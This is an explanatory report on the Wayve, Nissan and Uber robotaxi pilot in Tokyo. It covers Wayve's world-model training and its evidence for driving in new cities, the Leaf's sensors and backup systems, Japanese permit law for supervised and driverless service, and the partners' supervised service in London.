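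Wayve has used human corrections from the beginning. In 2018, it demonstrated a car that learned to drive in a day using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns from a reward. The reward was the distance the car covered before a safety driver took control. Learning by trial and error was feasible on a quiet road at low speed, but it would be too dangerous in central Tokyo, where cyclists may be hidden from view.

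### Practising in simulated traffic

Simulation lets a model make mistakes without hurting anyone. Replaying recordings is of limited use because they show only what the original driver saw. If the software steers further left than that driver did, the cameras should show a different view, and other drivers might react differently too. The simulation therefore has to respond to the car's actions, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop.

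A **world model** is a learned system that predicts how a scene will develop, ideally including how it will respond to the car's actions. In 2022, Wayve researchers built MILE, which learned a world model and a driving policy together from expert driving in an existing simulator. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) moved from simulation to realistic video. It turned video, text and the car's actions into small units called tokens and learned to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a sentence.

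Its successor, GAIA-2, works in three stages. First it compresses the video from each camera, reducing 24 frames at 448 by 960 pixels from about 31 million numbers to about 81,000. A second part, with 8.4 billion adjustable numbers, then predicts how the compressed scene will continue. Finally, the system turns the prediction back into video from up to five cameras at once.

To train the second part, Russell and colleagues mix a real future scene, x, with random noise, ε (not the error rate from the earlier calculation). The mixture is τx + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the real scene. From this mixture, the model estimates x − ε, the direction from the noise to the real scene. Its loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the true direction. Once trained, it can start with pure noise and move step by step towards a plausible future.

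Engineers can control that future, which makes it useful for driving. They can specify the car's speed and how sharply it turns, the positions of other road users, the weather, the time of day and the layout of the road. An engineer could reproduce the right turn past the van, then add rain, move the van half a metre and put a cyclist behind it. The GAIA-2 paper covers only roads in Britain, the United States and Germany, so it offers no direct evidence about Japanese streets.

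Wayve announced GAIA-3 in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and was trained on ten times as much data as GAIA-2, from several continents. GAIA-3 can generate dangerous variations of a scene. It can also show the same scene through a different car's cameras, which would help when Wayve moves its software from a test car to a Leaf. Wayve says early studies found that simulated results closely matched real driving, but the report gives no figures for this. The University of Warwick is working with Wayve on a government-funded project to find out whether such models are suitable for safety evaluation.

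Wayve presents GAIA-3 mainly as a way to test driving software, and it is unclear how much the Tokyo cars' software has learned inside it. Other developers have published clearer evidence about training. In *World Engine* (2026), researchers started with a model that had learned by imitation from more than 80,000 hours of driving, then trained it further as follows:

1. They looked for recorded situations in which the model would have crashed or left the road.
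2. They rebuilt each situation as a realistic three-dimensional scene.
3. A second model generated variations in which other road users behaved cooperatively, aggressively or hesitantly.
4. The driving model practised in these variations by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress.

The researchers also penalised the model for straying too far from its original behaviour, so that training for emergencies wouldn't make it worse at ordinary driving. In a test of over 10,000 simulated scenarios, the extra training cut the collision rate by up to 45.5 percent. In separate experiments on public data, it helped more in rare situations than doubling the amount of recorded driving did.

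The road test was much less informative. The car drove 200 kilometres without a human taking over, but a car that needed a takeover every 67 kilometres on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) comes closer to the Tokyo example because its scenes include parked vehicles blocking part of the road. In simulation, closed-loop training led to fewer collisions and more time to avoid them than an existing end-to-end system. The simulated car also adjusted its speed earlier as the situation changed. Like Wayve, Waymo (2026) uses a world model to prepare for rare events. In *World Modeling for Physical AI*, kashyap7x expects Nvidia, Wayve and Waymo to use their simulators for closed-loop training, but notes that no details are available on how GAIA-3 runs.

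Xu and colleagues warn that a world model's small prediction errors accumulate over a long simulated drive, and that the model may invent events that couldn't happen. A driving model could then wrongly learn, for instance, that bicycles always stop when a car edges forward. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it is still unclear how much photorealistic video improves planning, beyond supplying extra training data. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* adds that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Only road driving can confirm the gains that developers report from simulation.

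### How well does the driving transfer to new cities?

Wayve's main commercial claim is that its model can drive in places it has not been specially prepared for. By early 2026, Wayve had tested its model in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. It calls these drives "zero-shot", meaning that it did no city-specific fine-tuning beforehand, according to a release that its investor Ontario Teachers' republished. The training data came from more than 70 countries. News On Japan later combined the two figures, apparently by mistake, and reported tests in 500 cities "across 70 countries".

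A city can count as "zero-shot" even if the model already had some data from it. City AM misses this when it says that Wayve tested in the 500 cities without first collecting local data. According to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), the model had no prior data for 14 percent of the first 90 cities, or about 13 cities. For another 47 percent, about 42 cities, it had a little data from carmakers or other outside fleets. Wayve's own test fleet had already been to most of the rest.

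Fabris's slides give Minato, in Japan, as an example of a city with no data. This is probably the Tokyo ward, since Wayve also lists Chiyoda, another central ward. If it is, the model was driving on unfamiliar streets but with familiar signs, road markings and driving habits, because Wayve's fleet had already collected data elsewhere in Tokyo. That is a useful test and a fairly close match for the pilot, but it is much easier than driving in a country for the first time.

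The 90-city tour involved more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, about half of it in dense urban areas. Wayve did not say in its written account how often the supervisors had to take over. A car that often needs help can visit as many cities as one that rarely does, so without that figure, the number of cities shows mainly that Wayve was willing to try its software in many places and that trained people could supervise it there.

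Wayve has published somewhat more about how quickly the model improves with local data:

| Place | Local data | Result reported by Wayve |
|---|---|---|
| United States | First 100 hours | Fivefold improvement |
| United States | A further 400 hours | 40-fold improvement; close to UK performance |
| Japan, after one month | 1 percent of the data | Performance doubled |
| Japan, after three months | 2 percent of the data | One model performed consistently in all test markets |

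EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* describes the final performance in the American test as comparable to that in Britain, while ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International says it was "approaching" that level. The American test was harder than the Japanese one in one respect. Britain and Japan both drive on the left, so traffic approaches a right turn in Tokyo from the same directions as in London. In the United States, the model had to learn to drive on the other side of the road, and at first it performed noticeably worse.

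The Japanese results date from October 2025, after Wayve had opened a centre in Yokohama for testing in and around Tokyo (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, April 2025). EVMagz gives the percentages of local data, and UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) says that Wayve measured performance with its own internal metric. Neither report defines the metric. If it were the distance between interventions, for example, a doubling could mean going from 5 to 10 kilometres or from 500 to 1,000, and only the second would be impressive for a robotaxi.

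The percentages of data are just as hard to interpret without the total. One percent could be 100 hours out of 10,000, or 10,000 hours out of a million, which would be a large local effort. EVMagz also reports later performance gains of up to 275 percent in Japan, 210 percent in the United States, 190 percent in Germany and 150 percent in Britain. Since performance rose in all four countries, much of the Japanese gain may have come from general improvements to the model.

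In September 2025, Nissan began demonstrating prototypes of its next driver-assistance system in central Tokyo (Nissan, 2025). The prototypes, based on the electric Ariya, combined the Wayve AI Driver with Nissan's own lidar-based technology, so the demonstrations don't show what Wayve's software can do alone.

The evidence makes it quite plausible that Wayve can start in a new city sooner than a company that has to map it first. The evidence on how well the car drives there is much weaker. Nearly all of the numbers come from Wayve, and none of them is a rate of interventions or collisions in Tokyo.

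### The Leaf's sensors, computers and backups

The Leaf prototype carries cameras that cover all directions, radar around the car and at the front, and a forward-facing lidar. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights but struggle when the sun is low. Radar measures distance and speed well, even in the dark, but gives a coarser picture. Lidar captures shapes precisely, though heavy rain can interfere with it. If glare hides the van's edge from a camera, lidar may still detect it.

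Wayve and Nissan haven't published how many sensors the Leaf has. The Ariya prototypes had 11 cameras, five radar sensors and one lidar, but the Leaf's setup may well differ. The test car in Germany had no lidar, so the Leaf is better equipped than the end-to-end approach strictly requires. Including lidar raises the car's cost, but it seems sensible because the car may one day have nobody on board to notice what the cameras miss. Wayve says the Leaf can also carry extra long-range sensors for collecting data and validating the system.

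According to Autocar's *Leaf it alone*, Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion design also includes ultrasonic sensors, which are useful at very short range, and sensors inside the cabin. The Leaf has two Nvidia DRIVE AGX Thor processors. Wayve doesn't say whether they share the work or one can take over if the other fails.

Nissan's plan for "fully redundant systems" goes beyond the computers. Autocar compares it to the duplicated electronic flight controls of aircraft. In a car, the most important systems to duplicate are:

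- **steering**, where a second motor or set of windings could keep the car on its path;
- **braking**, where a second unit could still build up pressure and stop the car;
- **power**, where a second supply could keep the computers, steering and brakes working together.

Nissan has not said which parts it will duplicate, or whether the cars in the first phase of the pilot will have the full set.

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup. If the power assistance fails, the driver can usually still turn the wheel and press the brake pedal, though both take more effort. If the main power supply fails while a driverless Leaf is crossing the oncoming lane, the car could lose its steering, brakes and computer at once unless it has a backup. It needs enough working equipment to finish the turn, or at least stop somewhere safer, before anyone can come to help.

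Backups are valuable only if they fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that two braking systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they are fully independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. If both depend on the same fuse, and it has a 1 in a million chance of failing in that hour, the fuse alone makes total failure 10,000 times more likely than it would be with independent systems.

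Duplicate hardware does little to protect against mistakes in the driving model, because two computers that run the same model on the same sensor data will probably make the same bad decision about the van. Some developers therefore add a separate safety filter, which Xu and colleagues describe as a way to override an unsafe action before the car carries it out. Wayve and Nissan do not mention such a filter in their announcements about the Leaf. In the first phase, the Hinomaru Kotsu driver will have to catch the model's mistakes.

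## What does Japanese law allow?

Japanese law allows robotaxis with or without a person at the wheel, but driverless service requires more approvals. As long as a Hinomaru Kotsu driver sits in the driver's seat, the law treats the Leaf as a car with a human driver, and the partners need no special police permit. To remove the driver, they would need government approval of the car's automated equipment and a permit for the service.

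Three Acts with confusingly similar names apply:

- The **Road Transport Vehicle Act** covers the construction and equipment of vehicles.
- The **Road Traffic Act** covers driving and, since April 2023, driverless operation.
- The **Road Transportation Act** covers businesses that carry passengers, including taxi companies.

### With a safety operator at the wheel

Under guidelines that the National Police Agency issued in May 2016, companies can test automated cars on public roads without a police permit if they meet three conditions. Naritomi (2025), the head of the agency's automated driving office, sets them out in *自動運転の実現に向けた警察の取組について*, a presentation on police work in this field:

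1. The car meets the safety standards under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, or has an official relaxation of some of them.
2. A driver sits in the driver's seat, watches constantly and steps in during an emergency.
3. The test complies with traffic law and other relevant laws.

*Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by the law firm City-Yuwa Partners, says this holds for any level of automation, at any time and place. The agency's May 2026 paper on robot tractors, *ロボットトラクタの公道走行の促進に向けた警察の取組*, repeats that a road test with a test driver on board needs neither a permit nor a notification. The companies' word "discussions" is therefore more accurate than AFP's "approval" for the supervised phase.

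A safety operator remains the driver even on a trip where the software does everything. Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) explained why in *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について*, a notice to officers about the driverless permit. Anyone whose job is to operate the car as conditions require counts as driving, even if they never need to touch the wheel. A Hinomaru Kotsu driver will therefore have all of a driver's usual legal duties, including those after an accident.

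The car must also meet the ordinary safety standards. Since February 2017, the transport ministry has been able to relax some of them for test vehicles, such as those without a driver's seat. The Leaf is a production model with extra sensors and computers, so it may need little or no relaxation. The partners have not said whether they have asked for any.

**Fares** fall under the Road Transportation Act, not the police guidance. The transport ministry's slides on contracted management, *管理の受委託の運用の明確化*, include setting fares and terms of carriage among a transport company's duties, whether a person or software drives. Hinomaru Kotsu can therefore probably charge ordinary taxi fares on supervised trips, as long as the Leaf qualifies as a taxi and the safety operator has a taxi driver's licence. As a precedent from freight, City-Yuwa Partners describe a commercial trucking service with Level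 2 automation that began on the motorways between the Tokyo and Osaka regions in July 2025.

### What a driverless service needs

A service becomes a **specified automated operation** (*tokutei jido unko*) when a Level 4 system drives under its approved conditions and nobody, in the car or elsewhere, has the job of operating it. The Road Traffic Act does not count this as driving, so the car legally has no driver. But somebody has to help injured people after a collision, follow a police officer's hand signals and let ambulances through. Kagoshima Prefectural Police explain that software can't reliably do these things alone, so the permit system lets the authorities check in advance who will do them.

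The car needs approval first. Since January 2023 Japan has had safety standards for Level 4 equipment, which must be able to stop the car safely if it develops a fault. The transport ministry attaches written conditions to the approval, covering matters such as place, weather and speed. These conditions are in effect the legal form of the operational design domain.

These conditions can be narrow, as they were for Japan's first approved Level 4 system. In Eiheiji, a temple town in Fukui prefecture, seven-seat electric carts could travel at up to 12 km/h on about two kilometres of a former railway line, as METI, the economy ministry, reported in *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023). The carts followed a magnetic wire in the road and could not drive themselves in heavy rain, snow or dense fog.

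Companies also need permission for large wireless updates to automated driving equipment, according to City-Yuwa Partners. Wayve improves its driving model through further training, so it would have to determine which new versions count as large updates. If most did, the Tokyo cars might often run an older model than Wayve's test fleet.

The company that will run the service then applies for a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the local police. A service that crosses a prefectural border needs a permit from each prefecture, so a driverless trip from central Tokyo to Narita Airport would also need one from Chiba. The applicant doesn't have to be a taxi company, but a taxi company must be responsible for carrying the passengers.

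Applicants have to submit a detailed operating plan. The National Police Agency's application guide, *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024), gives examples of what is too vague:

| Part of the plan | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Route | "From A to B" | A route drawn on a map |
| Time | "Daytime" | A timetable |
| Weather | "No bad weather" | No rain or fog so heavy that the car can't detect nearby traffic |
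| Passengers or goods | "Goods" | Local residents and tourists, or the products that a mobile shop sells |

The plan also covers the cars, the address of the control room, staff training, procedures for accidents and level crossings, and a sign on the car that lights up with the words "automated operation in progress".

These examples suit a bus much better than a taxi. A taxi has no timetable, and its passengers choose the route. The partners might have to map every street they want to use, or persuade the commission to accept a whole district. Later changes, including adding cars, also need permission. Wayve's software may be able to drive in a new neighbourhood without an HD map, but a driverless service could still have to wait for a revised permit before operating there.

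The commission grants a permit if it is satisfied on five points:

- the car can perform Level 4 driving;
- the planned service stays within the equipment's approved conditions;
- the operator and its staff can reliably carry out their legal duties;
- the service is unlikely to seriously obstruct other traffic;
- it carries people or goods and benefits local residents.

The prefectural public safety commission has to consult the transport ministry about the car and its operating conditions, and the local mayor about the benefit to residents. In Tokyo that presumably means the mayor of each ward the service enters.

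Obstruction could be a problem for a very cautious robotaxi, because police reviewers check whether a service's cars would stop too often, stand in the road for a long time or drive much more slowly than other traffic. An applicant can submit the results of earlier trials on the same route, including passenger numbers and comments, as evidence of public benefit. The pilot's supervised rides could therefore help the partners apply for a driverless permit later.

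### The supervisor's job

Every specified automated operation needs a designated supervisor, who either rides in the car or watches from a control room. The supervisor doesn't need a driving licence unless the plan calls for them to drive the car after it stops.

For remote monitoring, the control room must continuously receive clear pictures from all around the car and inside it, as well as sound and the car's position. Supervisors must be able to talk to people in and near the car. The equipment must warn supervisors if the connection fails or deteriorates, and they must then end the automated operation at once. According to Kagoshima Prefectural Police, the pictures don't have to be on a screen all the time. That makes it easier for one person to supervise several cars.

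Suppose a driverless Leaf stops halfway into a narrow street because a lorry is blocking it, and an ambulance comes up behind. The supervisor has to check for emergency vehicles, police instructions, a collision or illegal parking, then make sure that the ambulance can get through. There are several ways to do this:

- **Give the software information or advice**, so that it can continue by itself. The National Police Agency has been working out the conditions and limits of such remote support.
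- **Send someone to drive the car away.** The law sets no maximum time for this, but the police check in advance whether staff can arrive reasonably quickly.
- **Steer the car from the control room.** This counts as driving, so it needs a separate road-use permit.

An ambulance can't wait 20 minutes for an employee to cross Tokyo, so a fleet spread over several wards would probably need staff on standby in several places. Their wages would reduce the savings from removing the drivers.

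If the Leaf hit someone, a remote supervisor would have to call the fire service (which runs Japan's ambulances), send a colleague to the scene and report to the police. A supervisor on board would have to help the injured person directly.

Japan's penalty for abandoned vehicles applies when a driver has left an illegally parked car, so it can't apply to a driverless car. Instead, the supervisor has to correct the parking or have someone move the car immediately.

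### Twelve permits and a target of 10,000 vehicles

The commissions granted the first permit in May 2023. They had granted seven by early 2025, according to the National Public Safety Commission's *警察における取組について* (2025), and 12 by May 2026, according to the Digital Society Promotion Council. That is roughly one permit every three months in both periods. The number may well have risen since.

The permits went to services in these places:

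- Eiheiji in Fukui;
- Ota ward in Tokyo, near Haneda Airport;
- Kamishihoro in Hokkaido;
- Taki in Mie;
- Hitachi and Hitachiota in Ibaraki;
- Matsuyama in Ehime;
- Shiojiri in Nagano, which received two;
- the city of Osaka;
- Kashiwa in Chiba;
- Tome and Minamisanriku in Miyagi, under a single permit.

Most of these services are buses, shuttles or carts on short, fixed routes. Hitachi's buses run largely on their own road, and Osaka's carried visitors to the 2025 Expo. None appears to be a taxi that picks people up wherever they ask, so Uber, Nissan and Wayve have no close precedent. The council described many of the country's projects as trials that were short or limited to certain areas.

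The government nevertheless wants 10,000 automated service vehicles on the road by fiscal 2030, a target the cabinet adopted in January 2026. It covers buses, taxis and other public transport, as well as trucks on trunk routes, according to the national taxi federation's *taxi today 2026* (2026). If every permit covered four vehicles, as Eiheiji's did, the country would need 2,500 permits. The target is realistic only if some operators run large fleets, which makes big-city taxis and motorway trucks especially important.

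Officials told a working group of the government's regulatory reform council in May 2026 that they had set no intermediate targets. According to the minutes, *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回） 議事録* (2026), the group's chair expected a full-scale shift to AI-based Level 4 in the 2030s at the earliest. That timeline is hard to reconcile with the Digital Society Promotion Council's hopes for end-to-end driving by 2030.

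### Why Uber needs a taxi company

Uber can run a booking app in Japan, but it can't carry the passengers itself without a licence under the Road Transportation Act. A licensed taxi company has duties that a software platform normally doesn't:

- setting fares and terms of carriage;
- accepting passengers, with limited grounds for refusal;
- looking after passengers;
- managing daily operations and drivers for safety.

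These duties remain even if the driver's seat is empty. The taxi federation also insists that robotaxis be at least as safe as today's taxis and that the taxi company be responsible for their safety. Its members have a commercial interest in this arrangement because it guarantees them a part in any robotaxi service. The arrangement also benefits passengers, because the responsible company is in Japan, where the authorities can inspect and penalise it.

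Hinomaru Kotsu's licence is therefore as important to the pilot as its depot and drivers. Uber could have sought its own licence, but it would then have had to become a taxi operator and compete with the companies that provide taxis through its app.

### The ministry's robotaxi roadmap

In its one-page roadmap, *自動運転タクシーの実装に向けたロードマップ*, the transport ministry anticipated several of these problems and expected robotaxis to enter service in 2026. It assigned most of the work to an expert group, which began in October 2024 and published an interim report, *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025), the following May.

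| Item | Deadline | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting management to automation specialists | Within the year | Outline criteria agreed in May 2025 |
| Requirements for operation managers | Within one year | The ministry decides case by case how many a company needs |
| Rules for booking platforms | Within one year | Covered in the interim report; no new rule apparent |
| Safety certification | Within one year | Guideline from September 2025; tests for end-to-end driving still in development |
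| Accident investigation | Within one year | Still under study |
| Compensation of victims | By the end of 2025 | Ministry report in April 2025; wider review of liability continues |

**Contracted management** lets a taxi company have another firm manage its business, with the ministry's permission, under Article 35 of the Road Transportation Act. The expert group has outlined criteria for applying this to driverless services, according to slides by the Japan Transport and Tourism Research Institute (2025). Wayve or a specialist firm could therefore run the control room without a taxi licence, while Hinomaru Kotsu would remain answerable to the authorities for the service.

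Rules for **booking platforms** may matter more to Uber. The ministry was concerned about platforms that register as travel agencies and charge customers for arranging a taxi, and it wanted to consider new rules for them under the Road Transportation Act. The institute's slides list no such rule among the measures that followed the report, and the main text of *Mobility Roadmap 2026* doesn't list one either. If the ministry later regulates these fees, that could affect what Uber earns from a robotaxi trip.

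On **safety certification**, the ministry's September 2025 guideline requires automated cars to obey traffic law, which can be awkward because human drivers often don't. Tier IV, a Japanese developer of driving software, gave the regulatory reform group an example from Shiojiri, where an automated car must turn left and then almost immediately right just before the station. The law requires it to keep to the left edge in the first turn, so it has to change lanes twice in a short distance. Local drivers turn directly into the second lane, and Tier IV fears that the lawful manoeuvre surprises them and could cause a collision.

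Wayve has the opposite problem, because a model that learns from human drivers may pick up the local shortcut, which is smooth and predictable but unlawful. Tier IV told the group that AI doesn't remove the difficulty, because developers still have to choose training data that matches the rules. Since October 2025, developers have been able to ask the National Police Agency about specific situations through a consultation scheme. The agency has answered about 80 questions, including one about the striped areas before right-turn lanes, which cars may drive over. But officials maintain that automated cars must follow the same rules as everyone else.

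The clearest delay is in **accident investigation**. The ministry wants the Japan Transport Safety Board, which already investigates aircraft, rail and shipping accidents, to examine accidents involving automated cars. The board would investigate the cause separately from the question of blame. The expert group considered which accidents the board should examine, how it would learn of them and what staff it would need. In July 2026, long after its own deadline, the ministry was still studying the arrangement and whether it would require new legislation.

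If one of the pilot's cars had a serious accident before then, the police would investigate possible offences and the companies would study their own data. It is unclear who would publish an independent account of why the software drove as it did. There should at least be data from the car. Cars with approved Level 3 or Level 4 equipment must record when the system is operating, and their owners must keep the records for six months. The rule might not cover a supervised prototype without such approval, but Wayve has its own reasons to record every trip.

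**Compensation** for injuries is mainly the responsibility of whoever operates the car for their own benefit, under the law on liability for car accidents. To avoid paying, that party has to show, among other things, that it took due care and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction. A report by the transport ministry (2025), dated 30 April, examined who this party is in new kinds of robotaxi business and how both conditions apply to automated driving.

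If a driverless Leaf turned right too early and injured a cyclist, Hinomaru Kotsu might show that it had maintained the car properly and that its supervisor had made no mistakes. But if the model's bad decision counts as a defect, the taxi company could still have to compensate the cyclist, then try to recover the money from Nissan or Wayve. That claim could be slow and difficult, because the companies would have to establish why a learned model made the car turn. In the supervised phase, the first question would probably be whether the human safety operator in the car should have intervened.

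### From a supervised car to an empty driver's seat

Japan doesn't need a new Act before this pilot can go driverless. Under the present rules, the partners would probably have to take these steps:

1. **Run supervised rides and keep good records.** The records can support the later application and show where the car isn't ready.

2. **Obtain approval for the Level 4 equipment.** This may be the hardest step, because the government is still developing ways to evaluate the safety of end-to-end driving. The ministry would also have to agree conditions wide enough for a useful taxi service.

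3. **Decide who will hold the permit.** Hinomaru Kotsu could apply itself or leave this to a specialist under a management contract.

4. **Apply to Tokyo's public safety commission.** Commissions publish a notice when they grant a permit, so outsiders would be able to see when the partners had reached this point.

5. **Start with the supervisor on board, if the partners want an intermediate stage.** Hitachi's bus service has run this way. The person in the car would no longer be its driver in law, although passengers might notice little difference.

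6. **Move the supervisor to a control room.** If the permit was for a supervisor on board, the commission would have to approve the change. The car would also need a reliable mobile connection along its routes. When a member of the regulatory reform group asked about places with poor reception, such as tunnels, the police agency replied that it would judge each case individually.

7. **Let one supervisor watch several cars.** If every empty car needs its own supervisor, the company has moved a job from the street to an office without saving any labour. The government eventually wants one person to be able to watch dozens of vehicles.

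This process can take years, as it did in Eiheiji. The operator there received its permit only six weeks after the equipment was approved, but a remote driver had begun testing two vehicles on the route four and a half years earlier, in November 2018. Tokyo's streets are much harder to drive than Eiheiji's two kilometres of former railway. But driving software has improved greatly since then, and the authorities now have more experience, with about a dozen approvals granted as of May.

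## What has the partners' London service shown?

Uber and Wayve already run supervised rides in London, where they opened a service to the public on 3 September 2026. The service uses Ford cars, and Nissan has no announced part in it. The launch showed that the two companies can obtain licences for cars with Wayve's software, put professional drivers in them and offer them through the Uber app. Three months later, no results had emerged that would let outsiders judge how well the software drives.

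### How a London ride works

Passengers who request one of three regular Uber categories (UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Electric) may get a robotaxi, which is an electric Ford Mustang Mach-E with the Wayve AI Driver. The robotaxi costs nothing extra, and the app shows the fare in advance. Riders can accept it or switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. They can also improve their chances of getting one by opting in under the app's settings, and Wayve and Uber counted more than 140,000 sign-ups at launch.

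When the car arrives, the passenger unlocks the doors and starts the trip from the app. A screen inside shows the car's planned path and is available in 64 languages. A trained driver sits behind the wheel, with a private hire licence from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. According to Wayve, riders can travel anywhere in London except the airports.

That is a very large area for a new robotaxi service, but it is weak evidence of what the software can do, because a licensed driver can take over wherever the software struggles. The companies have not said how much of the distance the software drives, or whether the drivers routinely take over in certain places.

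### The approval for 15 cars

TfL approved the service for "up to 15 vehicles on a trial basis for a year", according to a 5 August statement by Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's Transport Committee (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). Her statement is good confirmation of the reported terms because the assembly is the elected body that scrutinises the mayor and TfL. The statement doesn't give the trial's start date, so the trial could end in August or September 2027 unless TfL extends it.

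News reports gave different figures for the size of the fleet. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) reported 15 cars, and Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026) reported fewer than 20. Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) counted 12 at launch. These figures are compatible if TfL licensed 15 cars and the companies started with 12.

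The fleet is tiny. Kersley compared the 12 cars with the 45,000 licensed drivers on the app, or one robotaxi for every 3,750 drivers. Most Londoners who use Uber will probably never get one by chance during the trial.

### What has happened since the launch

Uber, Wayve and TfL do not appear to have published any of these figures:

- the number of trips, or the distance the cars have covered;
- the number of interventions;
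- the number of collisions;
- the number of complaints;
- the share of riders who switch to an ordinary car.

The lack of reported collisions is mildly reassuring, because the service drew a lot of press attention and a serious crash would probably have made the news. A scraped bumper or a driver braking just in time to avoid a cyclist might have gone unreported.

Waymo's American service gives a rough idea of how many trips the London cars could have completed. Waymo reports about 500,000 paid rides a week with more than 3,000 cars, according to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026). That is no more than 167 rides per car a week. If 15 London cars had been equally busy, they would have completed about 33,000 trips by 6 December. The real number is probably much lower, because each London car can work only when a driver is on shift.

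In June, before the launch, members of the assembly spent 15 minutes in a Wayve car in Islington, an inner London borough. Russell found the ride smooth and "really quite dull", according to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026). Olivia Solon of Bloomberg took a ride on a wet morning in launch week and noticed the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel, according to Popa. Short rides like these can show whether the car is comfortable, but a passenger would need far more of them to see a rare mistake.

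Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and long-time sceptic about driverless cars, gives a less flattering account in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026). He describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in a single-lane one-way street, apparently because it couldn't determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. Wolmar doesn't name the operator, and Waymo was also testing 24 cars in London, so the incident can't count as evidence against Wayve. But narrow streets in Tokyo will often produce similar situations.

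There is no sign that the fleet has grown or that supervision has changed. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported on 1 November that the cars still had licensed drivers on board, and no later change was known by 6 December. In their launch statement, the companies promised only to expand gradually, in line with demand, readiness and regulation.

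### How Londoners received it

The main survey of Londoners dates from before the launch. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,053 of them about autonomous passenger vehicles for the assembly, which published the results in London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026):

| Question | Share of Londoners |
|---|---|
| Oppose their use in London | 42% |
| Support it | 29% |
| Likely to use one | 29% |
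| Worried about how they respond to unexpected situations | 48% |
| Worried about road danger | 41% |
| Worried about system or technical failure | 39% |
| Trust the companies with personal data | 17% |

The 140,000 sign-ups are consistent with this, since they amount to about 1.5 percent of London's population and signing up takes only a few taps. Enthusiasts are probably overrepresented among the passengers, because they are more likely to sign up and anyone who dislikes the idea can switch to another car. High ratings from these riders would therefore be a poor guide to wider public opinion.

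In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) raised several objections to driverless services. The committee had heard about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and awkward encounters with emergency services. It had not heard a convincing plan for protecting a passenger during an assault or a medical emergency. The cars on trial can't take wheelchairs, and without a driver there would be nobody to help older or disabled people get in. Operators also based their safety claims on results from American cities, and the committee was not persuaded that these would hold on London's roads.

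These objections mostly concern a driverless service that might come next. The supervised service avoids some of the problems because a driver can call an ambulance or help someone into the car. The committee also gathered much of its evidence before September, and its summary still described passenger services as something companies hoped to launch. Its report is useful on the problems a driverless service would have to solve, but it doesn't evaluate the rides that Uber and Wayve now offer.

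Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at the University of Warwick, was more positive. He welcomed the launch but insisted that companies introduce such systems gradually, according to the university's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026). Khastgir also directs PAVE UK, a public-education body that Wayve, Uber and Nissan joined in May, so he is not fully independent of them. PAVE UK plans to draw up principles for responsible deployment, including the role of safety operators in early trials, according to the university's *Wayve, Nissan and Uber join forces with PAVE UK* (2026), and the partners could use those principles in Tokyo too.

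### Why the London cars don't use the driverless permit

The regulations for Britain's new automated passenger services permit took effect on 15 May 2026, and applications opened on 22 May (Zenzic, 2026). The permit is part of a pilot scheme that lets companies begin before the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force. Uber and Wayve instead used the long-established private hire system.

| | Private hire licence, as used in London | Automated passenger services permit |
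|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Always required | Optional |
| Who decides | TfL | The government, but TfL must consent |
| Legal responsibility for the driving | The licensed driver, even when the software drives | Not necessarily a person in the car |
| Length | One-year trial | Up to five years |
| Use in London | Up to 15 cars | No permit known |

The transport minister Lord Hendy explained in TaxiPoint's *Government to assess autonomous ride-hailing services ahead of spring 2026 launch* (2026) that a permit requires government agencies to assess both the service and the technology, and that the vehicle must be officially listed as self-driving. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the local licensing authority must also agree. The Department for Transport's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), requires this agreement from every licensing authority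 in whose area the service may operate. Traffic authorities must be consulted but can't veto the plan in that role.

The business group BusinessLDN (2026) pointed out to the assembly that a permit can also cover a service with a safety driver. According to Digital Policy Alert, that driver needs a taxi or private hire licence during the pilot period. Uber and Wayve could therefore have applied for a permit and kept their drivers. They may have preferred the private hire route because TfL could approve it without waiting for the new scheme, though neither company has given this reason.

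Popa reported that by 4 September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but in October the committee noted that the guidance still had no publication date. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, had warned in April that the cars must not add to congestion, according to Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital’s traffic* (2026).

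Observers disagree about what is holding driverless service back. Anonymous sources speaking to the *Financial Times* blamed TfL for not producing the guidance. Popa thinks the driver is present for legal rather than technical reasons. Kersley interviewed people at TfL and the companies and found several causes, including disputes inside TfL, city politics and the limits of the technology.

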